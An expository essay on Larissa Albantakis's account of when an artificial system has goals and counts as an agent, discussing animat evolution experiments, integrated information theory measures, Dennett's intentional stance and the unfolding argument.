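# Larissa Albantakis on what it takes for an artificial system to be an agent and have goals

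## Why goal-directed behaviour does not show that a system has goals

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis asks what it takes for a living or artificial system to have goals. She argues that we cannot tell whether a system has goals just by watching what it does. In her view, a system can have goals of its own only if its parts constrain one another so that they form a single whole, distinct from its surroundings, and any such goals must lie somewhere in those constraints.

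Albantakis is an assistant professor of psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Her profile at the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, *Larissa Albantakis, PhD*, lists a physics degree from Munich, a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Barcelona and, since 2012, work with Giulio Tononi on integrated information theory (IIT). IIT identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal power over itself, to the extent that this power cannot be reduced to that of its separate parts. The essay applies IIT's measures to the question of goals. Albantakis wrote it for "Wandering Towards a Goal", a contest run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi). It won one of three first prizes, according to FQXi's *Essay Competition Winners*, and Springer reprinted it in the contest volume in 2018.

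### A world with one rule

The essay starts from a case where an experimenter wrote the goal. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) studied animats, which are simulated organisms that sense, move and evolve over generations in a simple artificial world. The world is a grid 16 units wide and 36 high, with its left and right edges joined. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one unit down and one unit sideways per step, and each block keeps the same direction throughout its fall. The animat sits at the bottom and can move one unit left or right per step. It is three units wide and has two sensors with a one-unit blind spot between them. A sensor switches on whenever part of a block is directly above it, at any height. The animat catches a block if the two overlap when the block lands, and otherwise avoids it. In the simplest version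 of the task, the animat scores by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3.

The task takes more than a reflex. Unlike a block of size 1, a block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once, so one reading may be enough to tell them apart. But to detect the direction of travel, the brain has to combine readings from at least two moments, so some internal element must hold a trace of the earlier reading.

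The animats' brains are Markov Brains, which are small networks of logic gates. In this experiment each brain had at most two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors, all either on or off and following fixed rules. A genome encoded both the wiring and the rules. Each of 50 independent populations began as 100 animats whose brains had no connections. In every generation the algorithm tested each animat on 128 falling blocks, drew the next 100 animats with odds that rose steeply with score, and mutated their genomes. After 60,000 generations the average score over the 50 runs was about 94 per cent, and in 13 runs the animats made no mistakes.

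Animats started with a score of 47 per cent, even without any connections. When a reader asked why on the contest's public forum, Albantakis explained that such an animat sits still, and some of the blocks it should catch land on it while some of those it should avoid miss. An animat could therefore get nearly half marks on a test of "catching food and avoiding danger" without doing anything.

An observer can describe an animat that scores 100 per cent by listing its gates. The animat has at most eight elements, all deterministic, so the observer can use the list to predict every movement indefinitely. But nobody would call the list an understanding of the animat's strategy, and accounts such as "first it works out the size, then it follows the small ones" fit some starting positions and fail on others. The obvious shorter description is that the animat wants the small blocks and tries to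 keep clear of the large ones. For a perfect animat, this description always predicts how a trial will end, though not what route the animat will take.

The goal description is also the rule the experimenter used to decide which animats would reproduce. Anyone who had read the program could have written it at generation zero, before any animat had a working brain. Albantakis grants that the description captures real features of the animat's universe, such as the selection rule and the two sizes of block, but she doubts that it describes anything about the animat itself. She told a forum commenter named Peter that the lesson of the experiment is that even a clear-cut selection rule for a specific task need not produce fit agents with goals of their own.

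Selection also shaped human appetites, and Albantakis does not doubt that people have goals, so an origin in selection does not by itself prove that a system lacks them. The argument supports only the narrower claim that the success of describing an animat as goal-directed is not evidence that the animat itself has a goal, because the selection rule already explains that success.

Albantakis distinguishes between extrinsic and intrinsic properties. A property is extrinsic if it holds of a system as an outside observer describes it, such as a correlation between brain states and block sizes. A property is intrinsic if it consists in the constraints that the system's own parts place on one another. For example, an AND gate switches on only if both of its inputs were on. When the gate is on, its state rules out every past state of its inputs except one, whether or not anyone is observing it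 and whatever the inputs correlate with in the world. Albantakis argues that if the animat has a goal that matters to the animat itself, some mechanism of this sort must carry it, because a distinction makes no difference to a system that has no mechanism for it.

### Looking for the goal inside the brain

A natural response is to open up the brain and look for a representation of the goal, or at least of the things that the goal concerns. There is a measure for this. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define representation as information about the environment that a brain's internal states hold beyond what its sensors show at that moment:

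R = H(E:M|S)

E is the state of the environment, M the state of the brain's hidden elements and motors, and S the state of its sensors. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable in bits. The colon denotes how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and the bar means "given". R therefore equals H(E|S) − H(E|S,M), the uncertainty about the environment that remains when the sensor states are known, minus the uncertainty that remains when M is known too. For example, if both sensors are off and the block is equally likely to be moving left or right, the sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about its direction. If a hidden element retains information from an earlier sensor reading that determines the direction, no uncertainty remains, and R for this feature is one bit.

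Conditioning on S means that R excludes information M merely copies from S. A digital camera can store more than ten million bits that match the scene in front of it, but the light on its chip determines all of them, so someone who has already read the chip learns nothing more about the scene from the stored picture. Because M is a function of S, the two terms in the difference are equal and R is zero.

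Marstaller and colleagues measured R in larger animats with four sensors, ten hidden elements and two motors, which evolved over 10,000 generations to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. R rose as the animats adapted. Its final values correlated with fitness, which reflects how well the animats did the task, across 200 runs with Markov Brains (a rank correlation of 0.55), but not across 200 runs with artificial neural networks.

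Albantakis's first answer is that these larger brains reached values of only about 0.6 bits, whereas a single evenly balanced yes-or-no feature, such as whether a block is large or small, carries one bit. When a commenter called Rajiv asked about the figure, Albantakis replied that it matters only because it is too low for the animats to represent everything relevant to the task, even when they perform well.

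I would not rest much on 0.6 bits.

Marstaller and colleagues plotted R, their measure of representation, as an average over all 200 runs, only 18 of which ended in perfect fitness. R was higher when they compared brain states with the world two steps earlier than with the world at the same moment. Albantakis acknowledges that small brains and an easy task may explain the low value, but her main objections would hold even if R were at its maximum.

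One of them concerns causes. A high R means that an observer could infer features of the world from the brain's internal states, but the rest of the brain may not respond to those states. A hidden element that recorded the direction of every block but had no output would raise R without changing what the animat does. Decoders, the classifiers that neuroscientists train to guess from brain activity what a person is seeing, have the same limitation. A good guess shows that the information was available to the classifier, but the brain may not use it. Experimenters can partly meet this objection by intervening. Marstaller and colleagues describe a test in which they force a node's input to 0 or to 1 and check whether fitness changes, which can show that an element matters to behaviour.

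Intervention does not address the other objection, that both methods need somebody to say in advance what counts as a feature of the world. The environment in the 2012 experiment could be in 1,600 different states. Marstaller and colleagues reduced these to four yes-or-no questions: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or the right, whether it is small or large, and which way it is moving. They acknowledged that the choice reveals "a bias in what we, the experimenters, believe are salient states". A decoder likewise learns from labels that its trainer supplies, so both methods give information about the animat in categories that mean something to the investigator.

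Albantakis thinks the problem would remain even if nature, rather than an experimenter, supplied the categories. A correlation links something inside the system to something outside it, and only someone with access to both can use it. Her example is a neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical pulses from other neurons, and nothing in the pulses identifies Jennifer Aniston. A forum commenter named Jochen, evidently the fellow prizewinner Jochen Szangolies, offered a parallel from the American Revolution. One lamp in the tower of the Old North Church meant that the British would attack by land, but only to those who already knew the code. An account of meaning that relies on someone knowing the code assumes what it is supposed to explain. In her reply, Albantakis added that a mechanism that correlates with apples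 cannot mean "apple" on its own, because that meaning depends on others, such as "fruit" and "food".

### The case for taking goals at face value

All of this assumes that having goals takes more than behaving as if one had them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) denies this in *True Believers*. He describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional strategy, or intentional stance: treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. People routinely use the strategy on one another, and it also works on clams, chess computers and, to some extent, thermostats. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", with no further inner test to pass, and that the same is true of desires.

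The view is harder to dismiss than it may look, because Dennett excludes trivial cases. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is gives a correct prediction every time, but Dennett disqualifies it because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so the talk of wanting adds no predictive power. The same test rules out the motionless animat with its 47 per cent, but not a perfect animat, at least for an observer who has not studied its gates.

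Dennett also denies that goals vanish for an observer who can predict behaviour from physics alone. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street without ever thinking of a stockbroker as wanting to buy shares. He argues that they would still miss something real, because countless different finger movements and sounds could have placed the same order. The animats fit this argument rather well, since Albantakis and colleagues counted more than 330 distinct patterns of behaviour among those with perfect fitness, and one sentence about catching and avoiding describes them all. Dennett considers it an objective matter whether a shared pattern of this kind exists.

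A comment signed "Simon" on the FQXi forum raised the predictive view. The writer mentions the Santa Fe Institute and his own essay about memory, which suggests that he is Simon DeDeo, whose *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum* (2017) also won a prize in the contest. Simon found Albantakis's approach unusual because many biologists, he wrote, follow Dennett and adopt the intentional stance for its usefulness in prediction, whereas she wanted to find goals in a system's causal powers. He understood her to have shown that some of the animats only appear to have goals.

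Albantakis told Simon that he had captured the essence of the essay. She answered his related question about how to tell computation from mere dynamics, but did not discuss Dennett. She wrote that seeing a gate produce an active output from two active inputs does not establish that it is an AND gate, because one has to know what it would have done with every other input. Her point also applies to prediction. Even a long and well-predicted record of behaviour does not show all of a system's causal structure, which includes what the system would have done in states that never occurred.

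Albantakis replied directly to another commenter, Ian, who had objected that a goal is internal while perfect fitness is largely a response to outside stimuli. She agreed that having goals is necessarily intrinsic. She wrote that neither of the two animats the essay compares intrinsically has the goal of perfect fitness, though an observer may be tempted to say it does. This is a stronger claim than Simon's summary, in which only some animats lack goals, because even the animat whose brain forms an integrated whole has only met a precondition for having them. Albantakis added that she could not yet say what causal structure would amount to having a goal.

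Rajiv pointed out that all physical objects follow paths of least action, a quantity that combines energy and time, so one might credit every object with the goal of minimising it. Albantakis accepted the comparison and argued that least action correctly describes an object's motion without being anyone's goal, and that perfect fitness likewise describes the animat's behaviour without being its goal. Dennett could respond by asking whether talk of goals gives any predictive power that the equations do not, and for a falling stone it gives none.

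More experiments with animats could not resolve the remaining disagreement. Dennett can accept every measurement in this one and still say that the animat has a very minimal sort of goal, much as his thermostat has very minimal beliefs. Albantakis can agree that the pattern in the animat's behaviour is objective, but reply that it may still be extrinsic, a fact about how the animat looks from outside. She thinks there is more to having a goal because people know at first hand that they have goals, without needing to predict themselves. A reader who finds that persuasive will want to know what a goal requires besides behaviour. The experiment raises this question clearly because it provides both flawless goal-directed behaviour and a complete wiring diagram, but it does not show that Dennett's use of the word "goal" is mistaken.

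Albantakis accepts that observers will still talk about goals. The animats look like agents that act with intention, she writes, and "the reason for this lies within ourselves, not within the animats". Seeing certain movements as goal-directed has most likely helped people survive. A running antelope may mean that a lion is nearby, and it helps to realise this quickly. In science, too, a description in terms of goals can point to a selection process or a physical gradient that nobody has noticed yet. In each case, the observer can infer only that something caused the behaviour, which in the block world was a line in the experimenter's program.

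## When a system is one thing with its own borders

Finding a goal in the constraints among a system's parts requires a way to measure those constraints and a way to decide which parts belong to the system. Albantakis points out that physics helps little in drawing this boundary, because its laws describe how everything changes over time without separating an agent from its surroundings. Researchers usually take a subsystem's boundary for granted, but she wants it to follow from the causal structure itself, and she uses IIT to find it.

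### What a mechanism constrains

A mechanism carries intrinsic information only if it can be in one of at least two states and it matters to other mechanisms which state that is. Albantakis borrows a phrase from Gregory Bateson for this, "a difference that makes a difference". Two quantities then measure how much a mechanism constrains the system around it, cause information (ci) for the past and effect information (ei) for the future:

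ci(M = mₜ) = D(p(zₜ₋₁ | mₜ), p(zₜ₋₁))

ei(M = mₜ) = D(p(zₜ₊₁ | mₜ), p(zₜ₊₁))

M is the mechanism, mₜ is its present state, and zₜ₋₁ and zₜ₊₁ are the possible states of the whole system one step earlier and one step later. In each formula, the first distribution gives the probability of those states when the state of M is known, the second gives their probability when it is not, and D is the distance between the two. When the AND gate described earlier is on, only one of the four possible past states of its inputs remains, so its state carries 2 bits of information about its past. When the gate is off, three remain, and its state carries only about 0.4 bits. The amount of information depends on the gate's state as well as its wiring.

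The unconstrained past, p(zₜ₋₁), treats every state of the system as equally likely, including states that never occur in normal operation. This corresponds to setting the system to each possible state in turn and recording what follows. Observation alone would be misleading, because two elements that always switch on together may share an input without influencing each other. The procedure also captures what each gate would have done with inputs it never received.

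A set of elements can count as a mechanism in its own right if its elements together constrain the system in a way that they do not separately. Two elements can therefore form up to three mechanisms, and four elements up to fifteen.

### Cutting a system to see whether it is one

A system's cause-effect structure consists of all its mechanisms and their constraints. To test whether the structure belongs to one system or several, the theorist cuts the system in two by replacing the signals from one part to the other with random noise, then compares the structure before and after. Φ is how much of the structure is lost under the cut that changes it least. If some cut leaves the structure unchanged, the boundary around the two parts only reflects how an observer grouped them.

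In an invented example, a system has two elements, A and B, and each copies the state the other had one step earlier. If both are on, A's state means that B was on one step earlier. B could otherwise have been on or off, so A has 1 bit of cause information. A's state also determines B's next state, and the same holds for B's state with respect to A. If the connection from A to B is cut by replacing its signal with noise, B's state no longer carries information about A's previous state, and A's state no longer determines B's next state. A mechanism needs both causes and effects within the system, so neither element still qualifies. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same result. Φ is above zero because every possible cut changes the system's causes and effects.

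If we next remove the connection from B to A, B still copies A, but A takes its state from outside the system. Noise on the path from A to B would stop the copying, but noise on the path from B to A changes nothing because no signal travels that way, so Φ is zero. The cuts run in one direction only because each part of a whole must both constrain the rest and be constrained by it.

The figure of 1 bit comes from measuring D as a reduction in uncertainty. In the 2014 animat study, Albantakis and colleagues instead measured how much probability has to move between states and how far, which gives 0.5 for the same copy. Tanabe (2026) explains in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* that a 2026 refinement of IIT limits a system's integrated information by how uncertain its next state is. This could change the result itself, because the value can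 fall to zero in a system whose parts never fail. If A and B copy each other correctly only three times in four, the refined value is about 0.66.

To find a border, the theorist repeats the test on every candidate set of elements and looks for the set with the highest Φ among all those that overlap it. In one of Tanabe's two networks of unreliable copying units, three units form a single loop. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all three units are on, both networks give exactly the same probabilities for every possible next state. Yet the single loop has integrated information of about 0.49, while the other trio has none, because a cut between the pair and the third unit loses no information. The pair alone scores 0.66, so the border in the second network runs around the pair and leaves the third unit outside.

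On this view, overlapping sets cannot all count as wholes, because the same mechanism would then contribute its causal power more than once. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) replaced several earlier measures but kept the rule that the maximum of integrated information determines a system's border.

### The two animats compared

Both animats in the essay's title perform the simple task perfectly, and each has two hidden elements. In one animat, signals pass from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors, and no loop connects the two hidden elements. In the other, the hidden elements feed back to each other, as A and B do in the example above.

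The first brain has Φ = 0. Albantakis describes it as "a cascade of switches", in which any border around a set of elements would be arbitrary. It does have memory because, as Albantakis and colleagues found, each of its hidden elements has a loop onto itself. These loops do not count towards Φ in the 2014 version of the theory, because a single element cannot be cut in two.

In the second brain, the two hidden elements form a whole with its own border. The sensors lie outside it because nothing in the brain acts on them, and the motors lie outside it because they act on nothing in the brain. In either case, a one-way cut between them and the hidden elements would change nothing. The causally autonomous entity is therefore much smaller than the animat an observer sees, and the animat's sensors are part of that entity's surroundings. The experimenters had ruled out any feedback to the sensors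 or from the motors, so evolution could not have brought either inside the border. The border follows from the wiring, as Albantakis wants, but the experimenters decided part of that wiring.

The difference between the two brains is also small in absolute terms. In an integrated lineage that the 2014 study follows in detail, Φ averaged only 0.10 over the states the animat went through during its trials. Because the animats' gates never fail, the 2026 refinement could reduce even that to zero, so repeating the comparison with the newest formula would probably require making the gates slightly unreliable first.

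Albantakis thinks the border matters because of a distinction between knowing and being. A mechanism, like the Jennifer Aniston neuron, does not know what its inputs mean. Nor can the whole system examine its own constraints, since it is in one state at a time and cannot also hold information about all the states it might have been in. She concludes that intrinsic meaning must come from being a system with a certain cause-effect structure. For light to differ from dark for some entity, that entity's own structure must be different when it sees light. This requires a definite entity, which the cascade of switches does not provide.

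A reader can fairly easily accept the first half of this argument, that no mechanism reads its own meaning, without accepting the second, that a cause-effect structure amounts to meaning for the system. The second half is much closer to IIT's central claim about consciousness, and the animats provide no evidence for it. The integrated animat has two hidden elements and therefore at most three mechanisms, which at best could specify something like "this way, not that way" or "same" and "different".

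### When evolution favours a whole

Integration gave no clear advantage in the simple task. Of the 13 perfect lines, 6 had integrated brains and 7 did not. One of the perfect lines was stuck at 87.5 per cent without any integration, became integrated around generation 51,700, and reached a perfect score about 500 generations later. Another had become integrated by generation 9,216 as its score rose, but it had lost its integration by generation 13,824, and its score jumped when that happened.

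Albantakis and colleagues then made the task harder. In Task 2, neither block size can cover both sensors, so the animat needs memory to judge size as well as direction. Task 3 has four block sizes but needs little more memory than Task 2. In Task 4, the animat must combine readings from at least three moments. Each task had 50 independent runs. The last column below gives the average rank correlation between Φ and score along each line of descent.

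| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average final score | Perfect lines | Integrated among these | Best score without integration | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 6 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 16 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 0 | n/a | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 0 | n/a | 89.8% | 0.50 |

The shift from 6 of 13 to 16 of 22 could easily be chance, given so few lines. Task 4 is stronger evidence. Φ ended significantly higher there than in Task 1, even though the animats scored worse. All eight lines that scored above 90 per cent had integrated brains, and the best of them got 125 of 128 trials right, with an average Φ of 1.13.

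Another experiment kept Task 1 the same but disabled one of the two sensors. The animats now had to work out from memory what they could have sensed directly with two, and they evolved considerably higher Φ than animats with both sensors. The pressure towards integration thus seems to depend more on how much memory a task demands, given what the animat can sense, than on the number of things in its world.

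Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, attribute the better performance of high-Φ animats to their ability to fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections. Without feedback between them, an animat's few hidden elements can combine only a limited number of past moments. Feedback allows the same elements to be used again at later steps. Elements that act jointly also provide extra mechanisms without requiring more elements or connections.

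Integrated brains were also far more varied. Among the animats that solved Task 1 perfectly, those with integrated brains showed 332 patterns of behaviour, while the others showed only 44. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a population with so many alternatives would adapt more easily when its environment changes, since some members may already have what the new conditions require.

Evolution selected the animats for their scores, not for being wholes. They were limited to four hidden elements, and integration was a way to get memory with so few. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain with Φ = 0 could solve any of the tasks if it had enough elements and time. The pressure towards integration weakens or disappears when elements are plentiful, as they may be in an artificial system.

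### A copy without loops

The best-known objection to IIT rests on the same fact about spare parts. If a recurrent network runs for ten steps, an engineer can build ten copies of its elements and let each copy send signals only to the next. The resulting network has many more parts and no loops, but it turns the same inputs into the same outputs over those ten steps. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use the existence of such loop-free networks to argue that IIT cannot explain consciousness.

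Doerig and colleagues' argument against IIT has four premises. First, scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they interpret with the help of people's reports. Second, for any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs. Third, no experiment can distinguish the two systems unless it measures their internal workings. Fourth, researchers may not assume in advance that brain activity is a sign of consciousness, because they are trying to understand how the two are connected. A defender of IIT can then either accept that the feedforward copy is conscious, which contradicts the theory, or insist that it is not, which no experiment could support. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science.

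The problem may not be limited to IIT. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalised and corrected the argument. They showed that it threatens most current theories that predict experience from what goes on inside a system, as long as experimenters infer the experience independently, from reports or behaviour. Whenever such a prediction matches a report, someone could in principle replace the system with one that gives the same report but works differently inside, and the theory would then predict a different experience.

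In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) replies that the argument leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can check the report against the experience of seeing red. The feedforward copy produces the same words, but nothing comparable validates them, so its reports do not have the same standing as evidence. On this view, researchers should first test a theory on people whose experience is hardly in doubt and only then extend it to other systems. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) had already rejected this defence in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that science works with measurements, and that experience is measurable only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They allow that IIT "may be a good theory of something,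 but not of consciousness".

The unfolding argument explicitly exempts measurements of internal workings. For agency, that concession helps Albantakis more than her own reply does, because whether a system has a causal border depends on how its parts act on one another. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that has the same inputs and outputs at the delay they tested. Behavioural trials at that delay give no evidence about which is which, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. The measurement requires good access, though, because if one unit of such a network goes unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data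 from one step to the next.

Recordings cannot settle whether a system needs a border in order to have goals, and first-person experience helps little. People may know directly that they want something, but not that the wanting depends on loops in their brains. At most, their experience shows that goals and integration occur together in human adults. The reply carries over to agency only if a goal is by definition something the system experiences, and the essay sometimes discusses what it takes "to experience goals". In that case, the claim about agency depends on IIT as a theory of consciousness, and He and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers still dispute whether IIT is science at all. If a goal is simply whatever guides behaviour, the feedforward copy has the same goals as the original, as Dennett would presumably say.

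Doerig and colleagues also describe a way to add integration without changing behaviour. An engineer inserts a highly integrated device into a feedforward network, then adds a second network that reverses the device's effect on the signal. A feedforward animat with this addition would contain a whole with its own border and still move exactly as before.

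## When an action is caused from within

The integrated device in that example has a causal border but does not affect how the animat moves. A border alone therefore does not make an agent, and Albantakis's definition also includes a condition about action. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) credits her essay with defining an agent as an open physical system that has "stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" and can perform actions whose causes originate within it.

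The condition about action is meant to separate actions from reflexes. In the slides for *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis contrasts an autonomous mouse click with an automatic one that an experimenter triggers by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain. The explanation "neurons activated other neurons, which triggered a motor response" is true of both clicks but leaves out where each one came from. The slides state the condition more weakly than Juel and colleagues do, requiring only that actions be "(partially) caused from within".

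### The cause of a single event

A complete record of a system's activity does not show what caused a particular event. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Engineers can record all its parameters and every state it passes through and still not know which features of the board caused a given move.

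Their method starts from the event and looks at the states that the system's elements were actually in one step earlier. Every combination of those elements is a candidate cause. If the event concerns a single element, the causal strength of a candidate is:

α = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

Here y is the event and x is the candidate cause. The numerator is the probability of x given that y happened, and the denominator is the probability of x when all earlier states are equally likely. The candidate with the highest α is the actual cause. If a smaller set of elements scores as high as a larger set that contains it, the smaller set counts as the cause.

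When an AND gate is on, the probability that both its inputs were on rises from 1/4 to 1, so α is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 bits, the same as the gate's cause information. For either input alone, the probability rises only from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit, so the actual cause is both inputs being on.

Now suppose the gate is off, and the first input was on and the second off. Three input states would have left the gate off, and the second input is off in two of them. The probability that the second input was off therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so α is log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/2), or about 0.415 bits. The probability of the full state of both inputs rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits, but the smaller set takes precedence. The first input is not part of the cause, because the gate being off makes it less likely that this input was on.

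If both inputs were off, each scores 0.415 bits. The method allows an event only one actual cause, so the cause is one input or the other, but nothing determines which. In a standard example of such a tie, lightning strikes a forest just as someone drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Halpern and Pearl's well-known definition counts both as causes. In *What Caused What?*, the 2019 journal version, Albantakis and colleagues reject that answer because it gives a single event two separate causes. The choice matters for agency because a sensor and a hidden element could tie in the same way, and then there would be no fact about whether the cause was internal.

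The measures behind Φ give all earlier states equal weight, which is also a choice. Albantakis and colleagues defend it by arguing that how often a state occurs does not affect what it caused when it did occur. If one input to a gate is usually on and the other rarely is, they still act on the gate in the same way. But equal weighting requires the investigator to know how the system would respond even in states it never enters, which is feasible for eight logic gates but not for a brain.

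An action usually involves more than one element. The animat moves right when one motor is off and the other is on, so "move right" is a joint event. To find out whether a joint event has a cause of its own, the theorist cuts it into parts and compares probabilities:

α = min over cuts of log₂ [ p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y) ]

If some cut leaves the probability of x unchanged, the parts already account for everything, and the joint event has no cause beyond theirs.

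### Tracing the causes of causes

Juel and colleagues applied this method to animats in the block-catching world. One animat moved right at two different moments in a trial. At the earlier moment, a sensor and a hidden element, both on, caused one motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The same sensor and two other hidden elements caused the other motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and also caused the joint state of the two motors, with a further 0.415 bits. The animat's other sensor connects to both motors but played no part in this movement. At the later moment, it helped cause the same movement. The causes of a movement therefore can't be identified from the wiring diagram alone, because they also depend on the state of the brain at the time.

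The direct cause of a movement lies only one step back, so Juel and colleagues traced the causes further. They took all the elements in the direct causes, found the actual causes of their states one step earlier, and repeated this. They stopped after 15 steps, or sooner if only sensors remained, because the environment sets the sensors. They then divided the causal strength between sensors and hidden elements. If a cause consisted of one sensor and two hidden elements, for example, two thirds of its strength counted as internal.

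They expected hidden elements to contribute more in animats that had evolved under harder conditions. Each of the three conditions had 50 populations, which evolved separately for 30,000 generations.

| Condition | Sensors | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Populations reaching 80% | Causal chains | Internal share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 | – | – |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | longer than baseline | higher than baseline |
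| Hard task | 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 48 | longer than baseline | no higher than baseline |

The results support only part of the hypothesis. In both harder conditions, the causal chains behind an action lasted longer and were more varied, and hidden elements contributed more to them in absolute terms. In the hard task, however, the sensors also contributed more, so the internal share did not rise. The direct causes in that task involved more elements than in the baseline, but the hidden elements contributed less causal strength to them. Juel and colleagues suggest that the hard task requires responses that depend on context, since the animat must sort four block sizes with the same few movements, whereas losing a sensor mainly increases the need for memory.

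The one-sensor result calls for caution because it comes only from the 11 populations that did well. The main comparison leaves out the other 39. The measure also divides credit by counting elements, and an animat with one sensor has fewer sensors to count. If causes were picked at random from all the available elements, the internal share would average four fifths with one sensor and two thirds with two, so part of the difference may come from the method of counting.

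Juel and colleagues also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final event. In a familiar example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it seems odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. A chain of actual causes may contain such links, and the method has no test for them.

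### Actions at a coarser scale

Another threat to agency is that, if individual logic gates produce every movement, the gates may seem to do all the causing and the agent none. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) address this by analysing an animat at two scales. It behaves exactly like the best animat from Task 4. It has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors at the coarse scale, and consists of 72 logic gates at the fine scale. Each hidden unit and each motor is a group of 10 to 17 gates with a single output, and the gates update four times for every coarse-scale update.

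In the state examined, the three hidden units form a whole with a Φ of 0.213, while the 43 gates that make up those units have a Φ of only 0.032. In both cases, the cut severs the same single connection between two gates. It disturbs two of the 55 mechanisms at the fine scale but several of the five at the coarse scale, because a change inside one unit alters how the units constrain one another.

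The movement they analysed was "move left", with the first motor on and the second off. At the fine scale, each motor's output is an AND gate with two inputs of its own. The first gate was on because both its inputs were on, a cause with a strength of 2 bits. The second was off because one of its inputs was off, a cause with a strength of 0.415 bits. The two gates share no inputs, so the combination of their states has no cause beyond these separate ones. The fine-scale analysis explains why each motor was in its state but not why the two states occurred together. At the coarse scale, the states of one sensor and two hidden units caused the combination itself, with a strength of 0.35 bits.

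Albantakis and colleagues conclude that an irreducible causal explanation of the action exists only at the coarse scale. This conclusion depends on their account of what a cause is. They do not claim that the coarse scale improves prediction, since the gates already determine every movement.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, one coarse step lasts as long as four fine steps, so the coarse analysis covers a longer interval. The two motors share no inputs one fine step earlier, but they depend on the same hidden units a few fine steps before that. Some of the difference may therefore come from the longer interval rather than the grouping. Second, the experimenters set the grouping themselves when they built the 72 gates to reproduce units they already had. When they traced the causes of the movement back through the gates, causal strength peaked at the output gates of the hidden units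 every four steps. They regard this as an independent way to find the right scale, but a group with a single output is bound to create a bottleneck there.

The analysis also does not establish that these units are the animat's true parts. IIT requires comparing Φ across every set of elements at every scale to find the maximum, which was not feasible for 72 gates. Albantakis and colleagues say that smaller sets among the 43 gates, or groupings at some scale in between, may have higher Φ. The example shows that a coarser description can have more integrated information than a finer one, and that an action can have a cause at one scale but not at another. It does not show how often evolution would produce such a system.

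### Agents that behave alike

The two parts of the definition require different measures, Φ to locate a border and α to find the causes of an action. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) tested whether these and other measures agree when agents perform equally well.

The agents had to follow a path through a grid, with symbols along the way that told them when to turn left or right. In the simplest condition, the symbols always had the same meaning. In the other two, their meaning changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent could benefit from working out the current meaning and remembering it. Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions in each condition and kept the agents that completed every path. This left 97 agents: 50 from the simplest condition, 31 from the condition with two changing symbols and 16 from the condition with four. Each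 had at most four hidden elements. Some agents had loops between their hidden elements. In the others, signals between elements ran only one way, and the only loops ran from an element back to itself. Both designs occurred in all three conditions.

Albantakis groups the measures by what they capture. Self-determination is the extent to which a system determines its own internal states. Closure is whether the system forms an entity distinct from its environment, and Φ measures this in causal terms. Agency, in the narrow sense used here, is the extent to which the system's internal mechanisms cause its actions.

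One measure of self-determination has an observational version and a causal version. The observational version, which uses recordings of the agent at work, was close to zero bits in the simplest condition and about one bit in the other two, and it hardly varied among agents within a condition. The causal version, which relies on interventions as Φ does, varied considerably among agents that had all completed the same task. The observational version thus mostly reflected what the task required, while the causal version also depended on how each agent was built.

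The internal share of direct causes also varied widely within every condition, and it did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. One network from the simplest condition had a high internal share despite having Φ = 0 and low self-determination. Its hidden elements did much to cause its movements, but they did not form a whole. Another network had intermediate Φ and self-determination but a low internal share. It contained a whole, but its sensors were the main direct causes of its movements.

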